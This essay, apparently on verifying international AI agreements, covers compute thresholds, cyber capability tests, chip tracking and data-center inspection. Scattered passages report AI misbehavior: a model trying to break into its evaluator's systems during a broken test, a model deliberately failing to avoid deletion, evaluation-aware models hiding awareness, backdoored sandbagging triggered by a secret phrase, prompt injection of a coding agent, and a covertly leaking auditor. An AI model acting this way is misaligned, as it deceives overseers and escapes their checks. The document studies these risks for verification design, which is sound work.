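Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a 10^26 run costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Even with several such runs, most of the money must go to other uses, mainly experiments and running models for customers.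 A threshold for single runs therefore covers only a small part of the compute a company uses.

How much the experiments matter is disputed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

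Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that AI assistants are of little use to researchers who lack the chips to test their ideas. If Anthropic expanded its research compute to keep up with its assistants, the assistants account for less than half of the acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so halving research compute slows progress by 27%, and cutting it by 90% slows progress by 65%. These large effects support a limit on research compute in general rather than on the biggest runs. But even after a 90% cut, progress would continue at about a third of its former speed, and more AI labor could make up some of the loss.

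Compute also limits how many people can use a model. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A country with 900 chips could not offer a popular AI service to its whole population. It could still run up to 8,000 copies of the model in the example, each writing 50 tokens a second, if the chips were as efficient as in training. Even a tenth of that would be a large team of hackers, so the limit on mass use should not do much to reassure a government that fears cyberattacks.

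The parties could keep lowering the threshold as methods improve. If methods improve six-fold a year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years to cover the same capability. It would have to fall to 6.3 × 10^24 with four-fold annual gains, and to 2.5 × 10^23 with twenty-fold gains. Negotiators would have to choose within this 25-fold range, and a low threshold would cover universities and small companies whose models raise no concern. I expect regular revisions to work better than a fixed schedule, but the parties would argue again at each revision over how much inspection to accept.

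A threshold can also give early warning, even though it doesn't measure capability. With the same methods, more compute generally gives a better model, so new capabilities are most likely to appear first in large runs, and smaller runs reproduce them later. Notice of a large run gives the other side weeks or months to ask questions and arrange tests. If the model turns out to be weak, the parties have lost little. They would be wrong, however, to treat a run below the threshold as safe.

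### Which commitments compute checks can support

The table assumes that inspectors know about all the relevant chips and can trust their measurements.

| Commitment | What compute checks can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice of training runs above a threshold | Whether a large run took place without notice | Capable models from smaller runs |
| Train no model with more than a set number of operations | Whether the chips did enough work to exceed the limit | Distillation, and later training elsewhere |
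| Keep no more than a set number of AI chips | Whether the total is within the limit | How much better methods get out of the same chips |
| Limit the compute spent on AI research | The most that research could have used | How much of the work was research |
| Build no model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided | Which large runs deserve a closer look | Whether any model has the ability |
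| Keep no copy of a banned model | Almost nothing | Copies on ordinary disks |
| Let no model launch a strike without a human decision | Nothing | Who made the decision |

The limit on research compute is the hardest of these to classify. It addresses the activity that most worried the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", but an experiment and a customer's request can look much the same to someone measuring power or counting chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, and says that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. That could work when a company chooses its evaluators, but a rival government would want to check the reported allocation for itself, and would learn a good deal about the company's research by doing so.

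## Can a test show what a model can and cannot do?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when its testers prompt and equip it to do its best. The direct way to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, which a count of chips cannot show, is to let it try on a network built for the purpose.

The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, starts with "capture the flag" tasks. To succeed, the model must break into a program or computer, find a short piece of hidden text, the flag, and submit it. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty and reports a model's average success rate at each level over several runs. At the two hardest levels, it uses five runs of up to 50 million tokens. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

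Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real intruder may need dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work its way through.

### Why a failed test proves so little

A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. The testers may have written poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped it too soon, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

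A model may also fail a test by chance. Suppose it succeeds in 2% of its attempts. Ten test runs will all fail about 82% of the time, and the testers may well conclude that the model can't do the task. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success, which may be enough.

Results also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the American contractor Booz Allen found that every model scored near the maximum against a flaw that testers had planted. Nine frontier models all scored zero against a genuine flaw in a large software library, although one had correctly analyzed the component that contained it. These zeros are poor evidence that AI models cannot find genuine flaws, because Claude Mythos has found them in widely used software.

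Testers have to check successes too, because models sometimes cheat. AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for such behavior, but treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum. A sceptic can still check a successful attack by examining the record step by step or repeating the attack, whereas the record of a failure doesn't show what the model would have done with better tools.

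### The UK's hardest simulated network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a well-defended company network. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted by its designers, so a model had to find a way in that nobody had intended.

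| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

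AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to attack networks, so Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do. But testing without safeguards is right for an agreement between states, because a government that runs a model can remove them itself. The lack of a security team watching the network weakens the result more, since real defenders might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. So does a setup error that gave the models too much access at the start.

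Proving that a model can't do this would cost far more than $168. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 runs with no successes. At $168 a run, they would cost about $500,000, and the result would apply only to the network, tools and budget tested.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. Under an agreement that used it as the limit, results would have gone from no model passing to the best models always passing within one or two generations of models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy, and the parties would not have known how close it was to passing. A graded test gives more warning. The security company Irregular has a set of 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 34 successes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86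 for GPT-6 Astra, with none for either model at the highest level.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even a perfect test can establish only that the tested model lacks some ability. Certifying a model in use also requires evidence that it is the model that was tested and that later changes have not altered it.

AISI tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A developer could cheat by submitting a weak model for testing and using a stronger one. If the certificate includes a hash of the tested weights, inspectors can later compare that hash with one of the weights in use. They still need checks inside the data center to prove that the weights they hashed are the ones running.

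Developers also keep training their models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simpler network in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. This difference could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also solved an industrial control network that no earlier model had solved. A certificate for the earlier version would have been out of date even though the model's name had not changed.

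A hash catches any change to the weights, but it doesn't show whether the change was a trivial correction or a month of extra training, so every update would need a new test or a reason to skip one. Booz Allen's tests suggest that the same weights can also do more with better tools or a bigger budget, which a hash of the weights would miss. A useful certificate would specify the software and budget as well as the weights, and it would expire after a few months, because people keep finding better ways to use a model.

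### Can a developer take an ability out?

An agreement could require developers to leave dangerous skills out of their models. Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, tried something similar in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks, hoping to keep its general programming skill, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version.

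So a developer can reduce a capability and measure the reduction, but this one was modest. The model's predecessor had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the filtered model still scored more than twice as high. The reduction was probably small because finding flaws takes much the same skill as writing and correcting programs. If a second attempt at a failed task were as likely to succeed as the first, the filtered model would succeed within two attempts 96% of the time, more than the unfiltered model managed in one. The real gain from a second attempt would be smaller, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks.

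Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would raise the limit of what models can do in cyberattacks. That limit also rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, so it would be a poor basis for a treaty. An agreement would need a fixed score on a test that outsiders run.

The 90.5% score also means that a stronger version of the model existed, at least for testing. A certificate for the published model would not cover that version, and someone would have to find out whether the company had kept it. The certificate also would not cover later versions, which anyone with the weights and enough chips can make by training the published model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

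### When the model suspects a test

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It worries evaluators because the model could then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

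Models now often suspect that they are being tested. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put the rate of suspicion at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. IAPS notes that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure, with a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

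These figures measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. Considering that something might be a test is also weaker than concluding that it is one. A model that was just as suspicious during ordinary work could not use its suspicion to recognize tests, so the 96% would be more alarming if the figure for ordinary work were, say, 5%.

The figure also comes from alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave. Suspicion is probably more damaging there than in tests of ability, where a model that suspects a test will still do its best unless it has a reason to fail. In Hobbhahn's findings, models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

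A government could train a model to do badly at hacking unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The model would then fail a rival's test whether or not it could detect that it was being tested. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and it then fails their test. If a capable model would fail only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 2.4%. If a capable model would fail half the time, the chance is still 11%. If it would fail 90% of the time, the chance is 18%, so the inspectors have learned almost nothing.

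Evaluators can make it harder for a model to hold back during a test. They can make tests resemble ordinary work, read the model's reasoning, examine its internal activity, or briefly train it on the task to see whether a hidden ability emerges. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI a list of questions about whether the results might mislead. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Both methods are less convincing now, because a model's reasoning is a poor guide if it rarely mentions suspecting a test, and a rival government's answers to a questionnaire would carry little weight.

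Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. Evaluators could then change the model's internal activity and see whether its behavior changes, as testers did with Mythos Preview. White-box access is probably the best response to test awareness, but it makes testing more intrusive because it brings outsiders much closer to the weights than questioning the model does.

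In the meantime, an agreement could restrict models that succeed on a test without exempting those that fail. Negotiators would then need another basis for exempting weak models, such as small size and very little training compute, but capable distilled models could also meet those criteria.

### What Anthropic let METR see

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good indication of how much a company will show evaluators it trusts. It examined the pace of the company's research, which no test of a single model could measure. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

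*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. A competitor would learn a great deal from any of these. Even so, Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

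METR based its estimate of a doubled pace on a combined index of tests. Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

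Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own findings depended heavily on it. METR could also state its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic made extensive cuts, saying the information could help other developers move faster. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

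METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator with deep access can therefore disagree with the company in public. This is reassuring to a reader who already trusts METR, but a Chinese official would have to take an American organization's word about evidence that an American company had withheld. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, but that would not help a foreign government either.

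### Certifying a test for a rival

A rival needs a result that it can trust without seeing the model. Confidential computing offers one way to do this:

1. The developer gives the inspecting party a hash of the weights, and the inspecting party gives the developer a hash of its secret test.
2. Both sides examine the program that will run the test.
3. A sealed computer loads the weights and the test, confirms that both match their hashes, and runs the program.
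4. It releases a signed certificate with the two hashes and a "pass" or "fail", then erases everything else.

The inspecting party never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model on the answers because it never sees the test. If the chips are trustworthy, which is a separate problem, both sides know that the right test ran on the right model weights.

People relying on a test don't know whether it brought out the model's full ability. Human testers can spend days changing their prompts and tools, whereas a fixed program runs only the tests its designers thought of. One remedy is to put an AI tester inside the sealed system, where it could adapt its approach without revealing what it had tried. A cyber range like Zero Energy would also need a whole simulated network inside that system.

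A more ambitious version of this idea is an AI auditor that reads private files. Both sides would agree on a model, a list of questions and a few permitted answers, such as "consistent with the agreement", "inconsistent" and "cannot tell". Inside the sealed computer, the auditor could read training logs, source code and staff messages. After it answered, the computer would erase the auditor's memory, which is impossible with a human inspector.

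The fixed verdict limits how much can leak, even if someone has secretly trained the auditor to pass on information. A choice between three answers carries at most 1.6 bits. A hundred such answers could carry 158 bits, enough for a common type of encryption key, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions as well as the choice of answers.

An auditor could have read everything that Anthropic removed from METR's report and answered yes or no to whether the company's progress had sped up by at least half. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it. A one-word verdict would hide that uncertainty. An auditor that often answered "cannot tell" would be more honest but not much use. A state accused of cheating would also want to know the reasons for the accusation.

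The inspected party also supplies the files, so it could leave some out, invent others, or plant text that steers the auditor toward the answer it wants. The Next Web mentions a researcher who took control of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, in a similar way, by asking it to summarize a page. Each side could bring its own auditor to guard against hidden loyalties, but both auditors would read the same planted text.

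Before relying on an auditor, the parties could test it on the files of invented companies, some of which broke the rules, and count its misses and false alarms. But the auditor is also an AI model, and it might behave differently if it recognized a test. Mixing invented cases with real ones throughout the life of the agreement would make the tests harder to recognize and also show whether the error rates were changing.

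## Could hidden chips and data centers be found?

Tests and random checks can't reveal a violation on computers that inspectors don't know about. Even if a state declares 200,000 AI chips and uses all of them as agreed, 32,000 hidden chips would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheater will pick the way around the system with the lowest chance of detection, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but find only 30% of hidden ones, a careful cheater faces a 30% chance of detection, and better checks at the declared sites would not raise it.

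### Looking for buildings

Satellites are the easiest place to start because states can use them without anyone's permission. States with reconnaissance satellites already pay for them, and their rivals already expect to be photographed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to watch the other this way and forbade interference. An AI agreement could include the same provision.

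Analysts recognize a data center mainly by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how sites of different sizes would look if nobody tried to hide them. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of 2,000 square meters | Few buildings of that size |
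| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | A large share of commercial buildings |

By one estimate, satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW. This rests on a single program for sorting satellite images, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the estimate assumes no concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 chips.

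Infrared cameras may help find data centers in disguised buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes them as particularly promising because chips give off a lot of heat that is hard to hide. But thermal cameras would probably miss a data center on the seabed except in shallow, calm water, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Satellites would have a better chance of spotting it during construction, since only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and many of those can't handle power cables.

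An underwater site would also be hard to run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, and many such failures need a technician on site. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a cheater to prefer an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry.

### Looking for electricity

Power records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether American utilities could find a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households.

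A cluster with its own electricity meter would stand out because it runs day and night. Most businesses use far less power after closing time. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly constant load.

Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility found where power was going missing by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

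A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business is harder to detect, because its load is hard to distinguish from the business's normal power use. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts. If, as Parshall assumes, a host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, only about fifty American industrial sites could hide 20,000 H100s, roughly the number needed to do 10^27 operations in two years. Far more buildings could hide a small cluster. For a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a hidden network within two years, many of Parshall's scenarios require inspections on the scale of the 30,000 or so that the US workplace safety agency carries out each year.

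That seems affordable for a large country, but the method depends on records from local utilities, which reveal a good deal about businesses and which the inspected state could withhold or falsify. Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid. So the method is promising for a government policing companies on its own territory, but much less so for checking a rival government.

### Following the chips

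*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes focusing on tracking chips rather than inspecting data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip there and follow it to the rack where it will be used. Most data centers contain no AI chips, so inspecting them would needlessly expose unrelated secrets.

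In Baker and colleagues' scheme, owners register their chips, inspectors check a random sample at each site, and cameras watch for removals. This needs no new technology and could start within a year. It would also need few checks, since 300 random ones would probably reveal if 1% of a site's declared chips were missing. The register would expose where a country keeps its chips and who owns them. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than what the chips are doing, and there is a precedent for sharing such information, since the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were.

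The problem is the chips that factories shipped before anyone kept a register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Even an inventory covering 99% of the total would miss about 200,000 chips, six times as many as the hidden run at the start of this section needs.

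Customs and sales data could help find hidden chips and data centers. Governments already collect most of this information, so using it costs little, though sharing it would reveal companies' trade. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that exceed what a region's declared data centers need, and having banks report suspicious purchases. In principle this could reveal a hoard of any size, but front companies and false paperwork make it less reliable.

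Recent experience with chip smuggling is discouraging. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The Chinese company Huawei also allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

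The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about 25% of it, with 10% and 80% both plausible, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. These figures are guesses, so it would be a mistake to treat them as measured detection rates for a treaty.

Still, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for about 20 runs like the one in the example. The chips are spread among many buyers, and this smuggling is a somewhat unfair test of a treaty, because selling smuggled chips is legal inside China and a Chinese government that had signed an agreement could ban the trade. But if that government wanted to cheat, chips already missing from the sellers' records would be the obvious ones to use.

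### Asking a chip where it is

A register goes out of date when someone moves a chip, and a location check could reveal this without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a message signed with a secret digital key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip has moved, because network delay could also cause it.

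The check can confirm the location of a single chip without revealing the exact address or the data the chip is processing. It is probably cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's CSET, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

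CSET also thinks that advocates have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. Scher and Thiergart worry most about the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another computer answer in the chip's place. They doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a capable state. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the checks reveal little about chips in transit or storage. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or in a secret data center. The system can therefore list the chips to look for, but someone still has to find them.

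The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to verify the location of advanced AI chips and report signs of diversion. As of 12 November 2026, it was one of three chip security bills that might be added to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The US semiconductor industry's association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this."

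Nvidia has objected to back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of that name, quotes the bill as saying that it does not require them. This may satisfy American customers, but a Chinese defense ministry would have less reason to trust a system run by an American agency or company. An agreement would also have to cover Chinese chips.

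### Spies, whistleblowers and interviews

People who know about a site can reveal it even if it looks like a warehouse and uses very little power. Intelligence agencies can recruit staff as informants, intercept messages or break into networks. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But these agencies are expensive, their success is hard to predict, and they may be unwilling to share their evidence.

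A whistleblower program is much cheaper. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so they could spot false statements. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to block their reports. Inspectors would ask only a narrow list of agreed questions, to protect other secrets. Rewards could also help. Wasil and colleagues cite the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties and awarded $83 million to three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch.

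The optimistic case depends on many people knowing about a violation, so that at least one is likely to report it. The companies' papers credit 287 people with work on GPT-4, 529 on Llama 3 and 1,254 on Gemini. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95%.

However, a state can frighten all 300 people at once. If surveillance and the threat of prison cut each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them reports falls to 26%. Involving only 30 people, each with the original 1% chance, has the same effect, and this is becoming easier as AI takes over more of the research. A reward from abroad is also worth little to someone who can't leave the country.

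Interviews might catch people who would never volunteer information, because a large group finds it hard to keep a false story consistent. Polygraph tests would add little. The CIA and the NSA require them for all their staff, but according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

### How much do several layers add?

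Each method is weak alone, so most proposals combine them. Suppose satellites, chip records and whistleblowers each have a 50% chance of revealing a hidden site. If one method's failure doesn't affect the others' chances, the probability that all three miss the site is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the probability that at least one finds it is 87.5%.

Shared weaknesses reduce the chance of detection. If there is a 30% chance that the site is on a closed military base, where all three methods fail, each method must succeed about 71% of the time elsewhere to succeed 50% of the time overall. The three together then find the site in 68% of cases, and adding more methods with the same weakness cannot raise that figure above 70%.

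So it matters who controls the evidence. Power records, customs records and the chip register come at least partly from the inspected state, which could falsify them together. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on people being free to talk. A better combination would be satellites, foreign intelligence and sales records from chip factories in other countries, since the inspected state would have to defeat each one separately.

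Wasil and colleagues list ten methods, five of which (satellites, whistleblowers, energy data, customs data and financial intelligence) need little or no access. The others are inspections and features built into chips. They compare the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This assumes that the methods have different weaknesses, but the weaknesses they list suggest that secrecy and dispersal would affect several methods at once.

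Scher and Thiergart rely mainly on tracking chips. They expect searches for secret buildings to work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips matter, but to be too unreliable if smaller sites matter too. They think registers and inspections could be ready within a year, and location checks in two to four years, assuming worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

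Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" ways to verify an agreement, each of which should eventually work without the others. Three use technology in or around the chips, and still need substantial research. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. These could start soonest, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The plan treats satellite images only as a supplement, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

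Koopmanschap and Barten compared these three proposals with five others, including *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), which combines factory inspections and a chip register with satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, whistleblowers and interviews. That plan assumes a good deal of cooperation from chip makers and the state under inspection. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the eight proposals focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones, and the literature doesn't assess at what size the methods stop working. The 87.5% in the example is therefore calculated from a 50% figure that nobody has measured.

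### What if the chips are scattered?

A state could spread its hidden chips across many sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 MW, which is below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a state could easily afford it.

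But scattering the chips gives inspectors more chances to find some of them. On Parshall's assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations over two years takes about 2,000 H100s, or 125 clusters of 16. Suppose 200,000 buildings could each hide one cluster, and an inspector who visits a building with a cluster always finds it. About 4,700 random visits would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster, which is enough to prove a violation. More sites also mean more electricians, technicians and guards who might reveal the secret.

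This advantage disappears as training methods improve. If training the same model takes a sixth as many chips after a year, the state needs only 21 clusters, and inspectors need about 27,000 visits. After two years, the state needs three or four clusters, and inspectors need more than 100,000 visits.

Large AI projects are hard to hide because few companies make AI chips, large sites use conspicuous amounts of power and frontier projects employ many people. A state that tried to hide 100,000 chips in one place would face all three problems and would probably be caught, though perhaps not before it had finished a training run. It could avoid most of these problems by using a few thousand chips bought before the agreement and putting them in ordinary buildings with a small, closely watched staff. Governments could make this harder by recording new chips now, before they agree on any limits,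 because inspectors may later have to search for any chip that leaves a factory unrecorded.

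## Can declared data centers be checked without exposing their secrets?

Once a state has declared a data center, inspectors still have to find out what its chips are doing without seeing the patient records, model weights and military projects on them. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem, because the radiation that can show a warhead is genuine also reveals much about its design.

Engineers dealt with this by building information barriers, sealed instruments that measure a secret object and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes two examples. CIVET ran jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides could examine. TRIS used custom electronics built only to analyze a compressed version of a warhead's radiation spectrum.

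These instruments could be simple because they were used to answer one narrow question. Checking a data center takes far more complicated machines. According to a paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, three decades of nuclear research have produced no electronics that rival states both trust, apart from extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore proposed a barrier in June 2026 in which neither side has to trust the other's computers.

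### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a doctor asks an AI model in a declared data center to summarize a patient's letter. Under Cankaya's design, this happens:

1. The letter reaches a group of a few hundred chips through an optical fiber. A splitter, which is just two glass fibers fused together, sends a copy of the light to a network tap, a device that records traffic. The model's summary passes the tap on its way out.
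2. The tap can't tell the letter from the rest of the traffic. It cuts the stream into pieces and hashes each one.
3. Only the hashes leave the site, and both sides store them. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of what each stretch of it contains.
4. Later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random, including the doctor's, and sends its choice to the site over a one-way link.
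5. The operator feeds the matching traffic and the model's weights into a sealed room inside the data center.
6. Computers belonging to each side hash the traffic again, to confirm that it is what the tap saw. Then they give the model the letter and check that it produces the same summary.
7. Other programs check whether the model is on an approved list and whether the agreement allows this use.
8. If all the computers agree, the room releases a minimal verdict. When there is no problem, it contains only the hashes that the inspecting party asked about.

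The inspecting party never learns that a doctor asked for anything.

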